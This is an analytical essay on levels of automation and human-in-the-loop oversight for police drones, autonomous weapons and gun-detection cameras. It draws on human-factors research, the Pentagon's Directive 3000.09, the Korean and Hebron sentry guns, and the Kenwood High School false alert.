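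The pattern was much stronger in the six experiments that compared automation for informing people with automation for choosing their actions. The average rose to +0.68 for routine work and fell to −0.90 for taking over after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues think people who choose for themselves keep track of the situation, so they are better prepared to continue without the automation. For a police drone, the boundary lies between software that marks a possible weapon on the screen and software that recommends which units to send. If the recommendations stop, a dispatcher who has spent a year accepting them may be out of practice at choosing units.

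The figure of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. It appears to come from only two of the six experiments, because the correlations listed for the other four are not consistent with an average that low. Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin, which included Onnasch, ran those two experiments, and he and Onnasch also co-wrote the combined analysis. The boundary came from searching the results afterwards for an explanation, so it is better seen as a promising hypothesis than as an established rule.

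In one of the 18 experiments, Li, Wickens and colleagues tested people who controlled a simulated robotic arm with different stages automated. The task resembles police work with a bomb-disposal robot, such as handling a suspicious package. Each step up in automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but operators were less aware of the situation and seemed to know less about where the arm was.

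Software can also fail without breaking down. A plate reader that misreads a letter carries on as normal, so the error is harder to notice than if the software had stopped. The tendency to accept such mistakes, called automation bias, is a separate problem.

### Whether the results apply to real work

David Kaber, who had developed a ten-level scale with Mica Endsley, opened a 2018 journal exchange about these models. According to Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, he conceded to the critics that the experiments gave inconsistent results, that many used artificial tasks, and that the models might not describe how operators behave in complex systems. He still wanted to keep the models because they were convenient and nobody had anything better, and he called for more detailed ones. Endsley defended levels of automation as an important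 choice for designers. Wickens also defended the approach in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), arguing that simplifying the model in some respects and extending it in others would meet some of Kaber's concerns. He was defending his own work, since he had helped to write both the 2000 paper and the 2014 analysis.

Jamieson and Skraaning wanted to consider dropping the models altogether. They pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments had used anyone other than students, and that those four showed no consistent pattern even for routine work. With more automation, airline pilots did better, air traffic controllers and active-duty military personnel on a futuristic task did neither better nor worse, and military personnel on a task outside their expertise did worse. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment, licensed nuclear operators worked through complex scenarios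 in a full simulator with four levels of automated procedures. Automation made no difference to their routine performance or workload. It improved their awareness of the situation, whereas the 2014 analysis would predict a decline.

They also reported that people who had tried to use levels had given up on them. A US aviation working group found that several airlines had started with a strict hierarchy of automation levels for pilots but abandoned it, because pilots switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions in combinations that don't fit a single ranking. When a speaker at a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling asked whether anyone found the levels useful, nobody said yes. Rating each function separately addresses much of the airlines' problem. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that separate ratings are possible, but they expect them to produce a detailed description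 of each system, not a general prediction. A police department could use such a description to learn what a robot does, but not to predict how its officers will perform.

The evidence from experienced workers against the claim about breakdowns is weaker. Of the five experiments that Jamieson and Skraaning list, only the one with air traffic controllers measured how people coped when the automation failed, and it found no effect. After they published the nuclear experiment in full, which didn't measure this, Wickens, Onnasch and others replied that it was not a proper test of their claim. So experienced workers may well get less out of automation in routine work than students do, but hardly anyone has checked whether they also cope better when it fails.

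None of these experiments involved police officers or security guards. A bomb technician with years of practice is probably more like the nuclear operators, and a guard who has just learned to monitor a patrol robot is probably more like the students, who had a few hours of training. A department could test its own operators by switching off the software during an exercise and timing how long they take to find the suspect.

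## Human in, on and out of the loop

Rating four stages on ten levels takes time, and most lawmakers and reporters use a shorter, three-position scheme. A human is in the loop if the machine waits for a person's approval before acting, on the loop if the machine acts unless a supervising person stops it, and out of the loop if the machine acts and no person can intervene in time. A police drone that waits in its dock for an operator's approval has a human in the loop for the launch. If it takes off by itself and the operator can call it back, the human is on the loop. If it swerves around a power line faster than anyone could react, the human is out of the loop for the swerve.

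### From thermostats to weapons

The loop was originally a control loop. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with a setting and turns the heating on or off, which changes the temperature it measures next. Engineers say that a person who does one of these steps is in the loop. An officer steering a bomb-disposal robot is in the loop in this sense, watching the video and correcting the robot's course. An operator who approves a drone launch does much less, since the drone then senses and steers without help. Calling both people "in the loop" makes the drone's flight sound more closely controlled than it is.

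Engineers also use "out of the loop" to describe an operator's state of mind. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, used it for operators who lose track of what an automated system is doing and struggle to take over when it fails. An operator who is out of the loop in this sense may still have a working stop button, and so be described in the equipment manual as on the loop.

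A 2009 US Air Force plan for unmanned aircraft predicted that people would increasingly move from "in" to "on" the loop, monitoring decisions instead of making them. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) brought the terms "in", "on" and "out of" the loop to a wider public while arguing for a ban on weapons that choose and fire on targets without human intervention. It classes a robotic weapon as "in the loop" if it needs a human command to fire, "on the loop" if a human supervises it and can override it, and "out of the loop" if it can fire without any human input. The international politics blog Duck of Minerva credited the report with sharpening a debate that had often confused autonomous weapons with drones in general.

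Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and it included weapons with a human on the loop if the supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. This was sensible, because otherwise a manufacturer could avoid a ban by adding a stop button that the operator has no time to use.

### Directive 3000.09

Two days after Human Rights Watch published its report, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, a policy on autonomous weapons. The current definitions come from a revision, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The revision doesn't use the loop terms, but the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the directive's categories to human in, on and out of the loop.

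| Position | Directive's category | What the weapon does |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Semi-autonomous | It is intended to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected |
| On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | It selects and engages targets by itself, but operators can intervene and stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable |
| Out of the loop | Autonomous | Once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator |

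The rows overlap. Under the directive, a supervised weapon is one kind of autonomous weapon, so the main dividing line is between "in" and "on", and a weapon with a stop button can still count as autonomous. The Congressional Research Service instead contrasts supervised weapons with autonomous ones, as if they were separate classes.

The semi-autonomous category is broader than "in the loop" suggests, because the operator only has to decide which targets to engage. The software may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones selected and choose when to fire. The category even includes "fire and forget" missiles, which nobody controls after launch.

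Selecting a target has a fairly strict meaning. An operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. By the same standard, the pilot of a police drone that follows people would be selecting a target by choosing "the two men who just left that shop". If the pilot typed in "anyone in a red jacket", the software would be making the selection.

The Department of Defense has made only modest changes to its policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The 2012 definition of these weapons, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, differs from today's only in referring to a "human operator". The newer text drops "human" but defines an operator as a person. The older text allowed supervised weapons to defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden attacks, but not to select humans as targets. The newer one exempts similar defensive weapons from special review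 only if they target materiel (equipment). A Pentagon official who discussed the revision with Breaking Defense considered the basic approach sound.

The directive may soon change further. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year. The text on the department's website is dated 25 January 2023. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the definitions over replacing them.

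The Defense Department's directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person can meet this standard by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. Officials often describe the policy as stricter than it is. For example, a Defense Department official claimed in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the directive maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop".

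The phrase's meaning also varies between documents. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes targeting guidance that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. In that guidance, a human in the loop "initiates actions", and future systems may have AI initiate them while humans monitor. Under the usual definition, a human is still in the loop when software initiates an action, as long as the software waits for approval. A lawyer using the phrase in a police rule would have to choose between these meanings.

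The directive does not bind the police, because it covers only the Defense Department. It also excludes unarmed platforms, so an ordinary police drone would fall outside it even if a soldier flew it. However, its definition of force includes non-lethal force, so it would apply to an army robot with a stun weapon, and a police force that borrowed its categories could apply them to stun weapons as well as guns.

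### Where the ten levels fall

Levels 1 to 5 of the Sheridan–Verplank scale all put a human in the loop, because the machine does nothing unless a person controls it or approves the action. They therefore include both an officer who steers a robot down a corridor and one who taps "yes" to a computer's only suggestion. At level 6, the computer allows a limited time for a veto, so the person is on the loop if that time is long enough to use. At level 10, the person is out of the loop.

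Levels 7 to 9 don't have a fixed position in, on or out of the loop. A level 7 computer acts first and then tells the human. If it launches a drone, the operator can read the message and call the drone back, so the human is on the loop. If it fires a shot, the message arrives too late for the operator to stop it, so the human is not on the loop. At levels 8 and 9 the computer may not tell the operator, who can then stop the action only after noticing it some other way, such as on a video feed.

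The directive's definition of a supervised weapon handles this better than the ten levels do, since it requires that operators be able to stop the weapon before the damage becomes unacceptable. Whether a human is on the loop therefore depends on how long the person takes to notice a problem, how long they take to decide, and how long the machine takes to do something irreversible.

### Drones as first responders

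A drone used as a first responder is an example of this in an unarmed police machine. The table describes a typical docked system in which a pilot chooses which calls the drone answers, as operators do in Cincinnati.

| Function | What the aircraft does | What the pilot does | Pilot's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Leaves its dock and takes off | Chooses the call and approves the flight | In the loop |
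| Route | Flies to the address | Watches its progress and can redirect it | On the loop |
| Avoiding obstacles | Detects them and steers around them | Usually nothing | Out of the loop |
| Understanding the scene | Sends video, and may mark people or cars | Points the camera and interprets the picture | In the loop |
| Return | Flies home when the battery runs low | Can change the plan while connected | On the loop |

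The pilot holds all three positions during one flight, and the position can also change without anyone deciding it should. If the radio link fails on the way home, the aircraft follows its instructions for a lost signal, and the pilot moves from on the loop to out of it. In the 2012 directive, the Pentagon barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles from selecting new targets when they lose contact. A police department could similarly require a drone that is following someone to hover or fly home when the link drops instead of continuing the pursuit.

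Leaving the human out of the loop can be safer. A drone that had to ask its pilot for permission before avoiding a wire would probably crash more often. It is therefore misleading to call the whole flight "human in the loop", and also misleading to call it "autonomous" just because the aircraft steers itself.

American aviation rules also require something close to a human on the loop. Under Part 107, the Federal Aviation Administration's general rule for small drones, the pilot must be able to direct the aircraft even when software flies it. The rule bars one person from flying more than one drone at a time without a waiver. Police can also fly as public operators under a separate certificate with its own conditions. In August 2025 the agency proposed a rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight, Part 108, under which staff would mostly oversee aircraft that fly themselves. Departments were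 still relying on waivers in February 2026, so the number of drones one police pilot could supervise depended on the permission their department held.

### How many drones one person can watch

A limit on the number of drones per pilot is easy to check, but it doesn't measure the pilot's workload. Suppose each drone raises 15 alerts an hour, for things such as a possible weapon, a lost subject or a low battery, and each alert takes the pilot 45 seconds to handle. One drone then takes up 11 minutes and 15 seconds of the pilot's time every hour, and four take up 45 minutes, or 75% of the hour.

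If the alerts arrive at random, each has a 75% chance of having to wait because the pilot is already busy. The average wait is 45 seconds multiplied by the share of time the pilot is busy, divided by twice the share of time the pilot is idle, which gives 68 seconds for four drones. The table extends this to other numbers of drones. Its last column assumes that the software acts on an alert after one minute unless the pilot has dealt with it.

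| Drones | Pilot busy | Average wait | Alerts settled within one minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 5 seconds | 86% |
| 2 | 38% | 14 seconds | 71% |
| 3 | 56% | 29 seconds | 53% |
| 4 | 75% | 68 seconds | 32% |
| 5 | 94% | Over 5 minutes | 9% |
| 8 | 150% | Keeps growing | Almost none |

With eight drones, the pilot would need 90 minutes to do the work that comes in each hour. With four, the work is possible, but the software goes ahead without the pilot's decision on about two-thirds of the alerts. The pilot with four drones has the same screen, training and stop button as a pilot with one. The pilot with one drone is on the loop, but it is hard to say the same of the pilot with four. A policy that mentions only a supervising human would cover both.

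These figures are illustrative and rest on simple assumptions. The pilot handles every alert in order, even those the software has already acted on. A pilot who skipped these expired alerts would do better. But real alerts tend to arrive in clusters, for instance when several drones fly to the same shooting, and this lengthens the wait. The average wait also rises, and could double, if some alerts take much longer to handle than others. The calculation leaves out time spent watching video that hasn't triggered an alert.

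Experiments suggest that an operator's performance declines before all of their time is taken up. Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. Performance and awareness of the situation dropped significantly at 16. Cummings and Guerlain proposed that performance declines once an operator is busy about 70% of the time, and the pilot with four drones is already past that point. The count of 16 wouldn't transfer to policing, because a missile in flight needs much less attention than a drone following a suspect. The 70% threshold seems more likely to transfer, but a single task can't establish it as an exact figure.

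Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) came closer to comparing the positions directly. In *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, twelve people controlled one, two or four simulated drones manually, with software that acted only if they consented, or with software that acted unless they objected. The consent mode had some clear performance advantages over the other two. This is some evidence for keeping a human in the loop with up to four vehicles, though the sample was small.

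### Which loop, and which human

The three positions do not specify which decision the loop contains. CSIS analysts raise this problem for weapons, arguing that people still picture an autonomous weapon as the drone that delivers the strike, while the software that combines sensor data and assigns targets may soon make the decision. They would define any software that can select and engage targets by itself as an autonomous weapon, even if it only commands other machines.

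If software shortlists emergency calls for a police drone, the pilot who picks one, approves the launch and interprets the video is in the loop for the whole drone operation, but out of the loop for the shortlist.

"Human in the loop" also doesn't specify which human. CSIS counts three to six people behind a single Ukrainian or Russian strike with a small piloted drone, including the pilot, someone watching the sensors and a commander who decides whether to strike. A police response may involve a dispatcher, a pilot and the officers on the scene. In Chula Vista, the pilot saw that a supposed gun was a cigarette lighter, and the officers on their way had to rely on that judgement. The officers might have fired, but they had no part in identifying the object. This worked out well because the pilot was right. If a pilot mistook a lighter for a gun, there would still be a human in the loop, but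 that wouldn't protect the man holding the lighter.

In *Humans in the Loop*, law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) partly avoid the problem by defining the human in the loop as someone involved in a particular decision made with an algorithm, so anyone using the definition has to name the decision first. They also argue that lawmakers should say what the human is for. The person may be there to correct errors, take over in an emergency, justify the decision, treat the people affected with dignity, slow the process down, or take responsibility. Some of these jobs conflict. A pilot meant to slow down a launch needs time to think, while one meant to take over in an emergency needs to be quick.

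### Presence and control

A person in or on the loop can still have little influence. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight expected of them. He also argues that the policies make matters worse, because the promise of human oversight makes a faulty system seem acceptable. He proposes instead that an agency be required to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, then submit the plan to public review.

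Under Green's test, a police department seeking approval for one pilot to supervise four drones would have to measure how often pilots intervene in time, rather than just state that the pilot can intervene. This seems fair, since the department can take the measurements with its own staff and recorded alerts before it relies on the arrangement.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have tried to make the quality of human control part of the standard. In 2014, Goose called for "meaningful human control over targeting and kill decisions" in *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons*. The phrase excludes a person who presses a button without knowing what it will do, but it doesn't specify how much knowledge, time and power to intervene the person needs.

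In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for such control. First, the system must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to facts about its surroundings. Second, its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects. A drone flying without a pilot might meet the first condition if it reliably leaves when there is no longer a good reason to film. A pilot who approves every launch but doesn't know that the software also records faces would probably fail the second. On this account, how directly a person is involved in each action matters less than what the system responds to and who understands it.

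The Pentagon requires "appropriate" human judgment, rather than control, and deliberately leaves the amount open. A US government paper of 2018, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, calls "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of judgment varies between weapons and situations. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon's revised directive for not clarifying the term. Requiring a fixed number of seconds for judgment would suit some weapons badly, but an official who reviews a weapon against "appropriate" has little to measure it by. "Meaningful" control has the same weakness, and its supporters would need to define it for each task before anyone could enforce it.

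### What a statute can use

Defenders of the three positions can reply that a law needs categories that legislators, police officers and judges all understand. Few legislators would vote on the difference between levels 8 and 9, and a court could more easily decide whether a drone took off before anyone approved the flight than whether an officer had exercised meaningful control.

The directive shows that the categories can have legal consequences. A semi-autonomous weapon goes through the ordinary approval process. Most other autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive this in cases of urgent military need. The U.S. Senate's *S. 4697* (2026), which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June, would go further by setting design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and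 its title makes the same distinction.

The directive works because it applies its categories to a named function, the selection and engagement of targets, and adds conditions about the type of target and the purpose of the weapon. It also requires senior approval for a weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, even if its users mostly choose the semi-autonomous one. Police equipment needs a similar rule, since a software update could turn a drone that waits for approval into one that launches by itself.

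A police statute could follow this pattern in a few lines, keeping the three categories but attaching a decision and a time to each. It might forbid a drone to launch or start following a person until a pilot approves that specific act. It might let the drone choose its own route while a pilot supervises, and leave obstacle avoidance to the machine. For each supervised function, it could require the department to show how quickly its pilots can intervene while watching as many drones as the department plans to assign them.

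## Automatic detection with human confirmation

A rule that a drone may not act until a pilot approves assumes that the pilot thinks before approving. This assumption matters most when the machine also detects the threat, as with some border guns and many school security cameras. Software watches an area, flags a person it identifies as a threat and waits for someone to approve the response. This arrangement is level 5 on the Sheridan–Verplank scale and has a human in the loop. Both ratings depend only on the machine waiting for approval, so they stay the same whether the reviewer studies every alert or approves each one as it arrives.

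### South Korea's border gun

The SGR-A1 is the sentry that comes closest to full autonomy. South Korea began funding it in 2003 to replace soldiers on guard duty along the demilitarised zone, the strip about 250 kilometres long that separates it from North Korea. Samsung Techwin and its partners had prototypes by 2006. The gun uses a heat camera and a laser rangefinder to detect and track people up to about four kilometres away by day and two at night, and it can carry a machine gun or a grenade launcher. By default, it treats anyone it detects in the zone as an enemy and prompts them for a spoken access code.

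Accounts differ on what happens if the person gives no code. In 2008, researchers at California Polytechnic State University wrote in a study for the US Navy that either a soldier could fire the gun or the robot could fire it in "fully-automatic (autonomous) mode". Several news organisations repeated this. In 2010 a Samsung Techwin spokesman, Huh Kwang-hak, denied it and said the robots could watch automatically but "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures".

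Both sides could be partly right. *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (Kumagai, 2007) quotes a Samsung engineer who thought a human should make the final decision to shoot, but it also reports that the gun had an automatic mode. Samsung may have built the mode and the army may never have switched it on, or a later version may have lacked it. Outsiders can't check, because the programme is classified and even the number of guns in use is unknown. *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (McNeil, 2022) lists the guns on the Korean border among remote-controlled weapons, which fits Samsung's account, but only in passing.

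If Samsung is right, the gun is at level 5 with a human in the loop. If the automatic mode exists and an operator can override it, the gun is at level 6 or 7 in that mode, with a human on the loop at best. The rating therefore depends on a setting that nobody outside the programme can see.

The border also makes the machine's analysis unusually easy. Few people have any reason to walk there, so under the army's rules, detecting a person is nearly enough to identify an enemy. On a city street, however, an officer who confirms an alert about a man with a gun has to judge whether the object is a gun and, in the many American states that allow people to carry one openly, whether the man is doing anything wrong.

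### The turret in Hebron

In September 2022 the newspaper Haaretz reported that the Israeli army had installed a remotely controlled weapon above a checkpoint on Shuhada Street in Hebron, in the occupied West Bank (The New Arab, *Israel installs remote-controlled weapons system at Hebron checkpoint, alarming Palestinians*, 26 September 2022). The weapon, made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter, can fire stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets. According to VICE, the army told Haaretz that it was examining remote control for approved crowd-dispersal methods and that this did not include live gunfire.

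McNeil, reporting for the Associated Press that November, described two more turrets on a guard tower over the Al-Aroub refugee camp. Soldiers inside a tower choose a target on a screen and press a button to fire. Smart Shooter's chief executive, Michal Mor, told him that a person always selects the target and the type of ammunition, and that there is always "a man in the loop". The soldier can lock the turret onto a part of someone's body. The turret then fires only after its software has accounted for wind speed, distance and velocity, so the software partly determines when it fires.

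The Korean SGR-A1 finds a person and a soldier responds, whereas in Hebron, by Mor's account, the soldier finds the person and the machine follows and aims, which is closer to teleoperation with aiming assistance. "Man in the loop" covers both. The phrase came from the seller, and although McNeil's description agrees with it, neither he nor anyone else seems to have tested the system independently.

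The OECD's international database of AI incidents presents the turret as much more autonomous. Its entry *Israel Deploys AI-Controlled Machine Gun at Hebron Checkpoint* (2022) describes a system that "autonomously tracks and fires at targets". The summary is labeled as AI-generated, and McNeil's reporting supports the claim about autonomous tracking but contradicts the claim about autonomous firing. A researcher who used the database to count autonomous weapons would wrongly include this one.

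Residents of Al-Aroub told McNeil that the turrets fire without warning and have repeatedly drenched the hillside in gas. A student called the weapon "even faster than the soldiers". Speed doesn't prove that the turret fires by itself, since a soldier who no longer has to aim would also be quicker, but it is relevant to how much thought goes into each shot. The soldier also has much less control over who suffers from the gas than over the choice of target. Even if the soldier selects a stone-thrower with care, the gas will still reach a nearby shopkeeper who keeps his door and windows shut.

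Supporters also have a reasonable case. The army argues that the system lets soldiers aim at less sensitive parts of the body and avoid bystanders. Paul Scharre, a former US Army sniper at the Center for a New American Security, told McNeil that automated systems could reduce violence because they aim better and feel no emotion. Judging whether the turrets have done so in practice would require information the army hasn't published, such as how long soldiers look before they fire and how often they decide not to. Little seems to have come out about either since 2022.

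### What a reviewer changes

Much depends on the reviewer, because even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts when few people are armed. Suppose that cameras at a railway station scan 10,000 people a day, one of whom is carrying a gun. If the software catches 95% of armed people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it will produce an average of about ten false alerts a day and slightly less than one true one. Only about 9% of the alerts will be true.

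The figures in the table are invented for illustration. Over 100 days, 100 armed people pass the cameras, and the software flags 95 of them, along with about 1,000 people who have no gun.

| Reviewer | True alerts sent to police | False alerts sent to police | Share that are true | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 95 | 1,000 | 9% | 7 or higher |
| Approves everything | 95 | 1,000 | 9% | 5 |
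| Rejects 80% of the false alerts and none of the true ones | 95 | 200 | 32% | 5 |
| Rejects 80% of all alerts at random | 19 | 200 | 9% | 5 |

The careful reviewer spares 800 people a visit from armed police. With a reviewer who approves everything, the result is the same as if the software had called the police by itself, even though the system has dropped from level 7 to level 5. In that case, a law requiring level 5 would only add a person to blame.

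A high rejection rate is poor evidence of careful review unless the auditor also knows how many alerts for real guns the reviewer rejected. The last reviewer in the table rejects four in five alerts overall and as many false alerts as the careful reviewer, but also lets through 76 armed people whom the software had detected. The police who respond are no more likely than before to find a gun.

Even the careful reviewer sends police to two unarmed people for every armed one. For 90% of the alerts sent to police to be true, a reviewer would have to reject about 99% of the false alerts and none of the true ones. If an armed person came through only once every ten days, fewer than 1% of the software's alerts would be true, and only about 5% of those the careful reviewer passed on would be. Schools are probably closer to this case than to the first.

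A reviewer also cannot help with the five armed people the software missed. In January 2025 a student shot and killed a classmate at Antioch High School in Nashville, which had a working gun-detection system. Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026) reports that the system gave no alert before the shooting began, so no reviewer had anything to confirm. A survivor is suing. Human confirmation filters out false alarms but does not reduce missed detections, and a level 5 rating does not show this limitation.

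### Why people agree with the machine

The careful reviewer's 80% is an assumption, and many people would not reach it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and discount evidence against it. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong suggestion, such as by sending police to a student whose snack was flagged as a gun. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as could happen if a guard relaxes when the gun detector gives no alert.

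Experienced professionals also act on false automated alerts. In a simulator experiment that Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues published in 1998, airline pilots got a false warning of an engine fire while their other instruments showed a healthy engine. All the pilots who received the warning shut the engine down, though in interviews they insisted that they would only reduce its power to idle. A police department should likewise expect its reviewers to sincerely overstate how carefully they check alerts.

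Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested a setup closer to a sentry. In two experiments, several hundred people controlled a simulated armed drone. They saw a quick series of aerial pictures, each marked as showing enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and they had to say whether it showed enemies or civilians and whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave its opinion, and they could change their answers. The robot's advice was random, and the researchers had warned people that it could be wrong. When it disagreed with them, people reversed their decision in more than half of cases in the first experiment and about two-thirds in the second. Their accuracy fell from about 70% on their first answers to about 50% on their final ones.

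The participants saw each picture for less than a second and could not look again, so it wasn't foolish to give some weight to a second opinion, unless they realised that it was worthless. A reviewer who has a few seconds and a single blurred still is in the same position. The experiment shows what confirmation is worth when the person has no independent way to check, but it is weak evidence about a reviewer who can zoom in, watch the video or telephone somebody on the scene.

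People's knowledge of AI also seems to affect how much they rely on its advice, but the relationship isn't linear. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile and then let them revise their answers, in some cases after advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those with a little more knowledge relied on it too heavily, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, who bore no consequences for a mistake. If the pattern holds for police, though, a half-day course on new software could lead officers to rely on it too heavily.

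Police officers have taken part in at least one such experiment. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *"Just like I thought"*, gave Dutch officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of predictive policing software. Some recommendations matched the officers' professional intuition and others contradicted it, and only some came with an explanation. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their intuition, and the explanations made no measurable difference.

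This is better news than the missile experiment, since officers who ignore advice they think is wrong can catch some of the software's mistakes. But they are less likely to catch mistakes they share with the software. If the software tends to flag teenagers standing around at night, and the officer already finds them suspicious, the officer will approve those alerts most readily. In the table's terms, this reviewer might reject 80% of the false alerts about elderly women and very few of those about boys.

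Practice alone doesn't seem to stop reviewers from making errors in checking matches. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White and colleagues (2015) studied how well people check the lists of possible matches that face recognition software produces from passport photographs. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, while specialist examiners with much more training did better than both by 20 percentage points. A department could reasonably conclude that it should choose and train its reviewers carefully, and that it probably shouldn't assign whoever is on shift.

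### The alert at Kenwood High School

The best-documented failure of this arrangement involved fixed cameras in Baltimore County, Maryland, and happened even though the human reviewers were right. The county's schools use Omnilert, software that searches images from more than 7,000 existing cameras for objects that look like guns. Nobody could watch that many cameras, so there is a good case for automating the first look. When the software flags something, the company's monitoring staff check it and forward what they think is serious to the school district.

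On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice when the software flagged the bag of Doritos he had been eating. The company's staff checked the image, and a spokesman told The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, that they "verified" it because it closely resembled a gun being held. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives a timeline of what followed.

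| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert to the district |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police department representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because school hours are over |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

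The officers pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed and searched him, and found the bag. By then the cancellation was 17 minutes old.

Principals and other staff receive the alerts and cancellations, but the district says these messages are for awareness only. The reviewers are supposed to decide whether to call the police. The principal apparently missed the cancellation. The district's spokeswoman first said that the principal had followed protocol, then that administrators are expected to deal directly with the central security staff. Some later accounts confuse the order of events. Brookings, a Washington think tank, wrote that the school's police officer cleared the alert after the principal had called the police. The district's timeline is more reliable because it gives times and the district held the records, although the district has an interest in showing that its reviewers acted promptly.

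The Banner reported that Maryland's inspector general for education investigated and sent the findings to the superintendent, and that the district said the findings confirmed its own review. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), an article that Newsweek produced with an AI assistant, summarises the findings. Someone who enlarged the picture or watched the video on a phone could miss the notice that the alert had been cancelled. The district's procedures also allowed staff to pass a cancelled alert to police as if it were still active.

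In the district's design, a call to the police is at level 5, which requires human approval. The reviewers refused, and the software did not call the police. But the alert had also gone to people who had no role in approving it, and one of them called a police officer. The scale describes one path from the machine to the response, but the school had two, and the reviewers on the first could not block the second.

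Two sets of human reviewers also disagreed about the same object within about two minutes. Omnilert's spokesman said that even now the image looks like a gun to most people. Allen, who was shown the picture by police, said it looked like a bag of chips. Outsiders can't judge who is right because the company won't publish the image. Omnilert advertises that its staff can verify an alert "in as little as three seconds" and that a response, which may include sending police, can begin two seconds later. Speed is valuable if someone is about to start shooting, but three seconds is little time to reconsider a picture that arrived labelled as a gun, and according to the students' lawsuit the software had put the probability at 90%.

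Allen is Black, and his grandfather asked whether race had played a part. The district says that all alerts concern objects, not individuals. This may be true of the software, but the people who review an alert see who is holding the object. The Dutch experiment suggests that reviewers' expectations can affect which alerts they believe. No public evidence shows whether this happened at Kenwood.

Allen and three other students sued the company, the county, school officials and police officers in November 2026. They allege that the schools used the technology with "no standards or protocols" to guard against false alerts (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). The district did have a protocol, under which trained reviewers cleared the alert within two minutes. The stronger complaint is that the protocol relied on everyone who saw the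 alert also seeing the cancellation.

### When confirmation works

Kenwood also supports human review. The district's reviewers took less than two minutes to see what the software and the company's staff had missed, and if the principal had relied on them, Allen would have gone home without knowing about the alert. According to Matthews, the inspector general found that the company's monitors filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. If both figures cover the same period, police were needed for fewer than one in 2,500 flags. Without reviewers, the schools would have had to switch the system off within days.

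Some of the remaining alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so not all were mistakes. The published percentages also don't show that the filtering was good, because they don't measure whether the monitors dismissed any alerts for real guns.

Reviewers seem to do well when they have time, information that the machine didn't use and the authority to refuse. Time depends partly on staffing, since a reviewer with several alerts waiting is under pressure to clear them, and partly on the threat. A reviewer usually has a minute to take a second look at a person walking across a car park with something in his hand, but not at a person raising a rifle. A single time limit would be too short for the first case or too long for the second.

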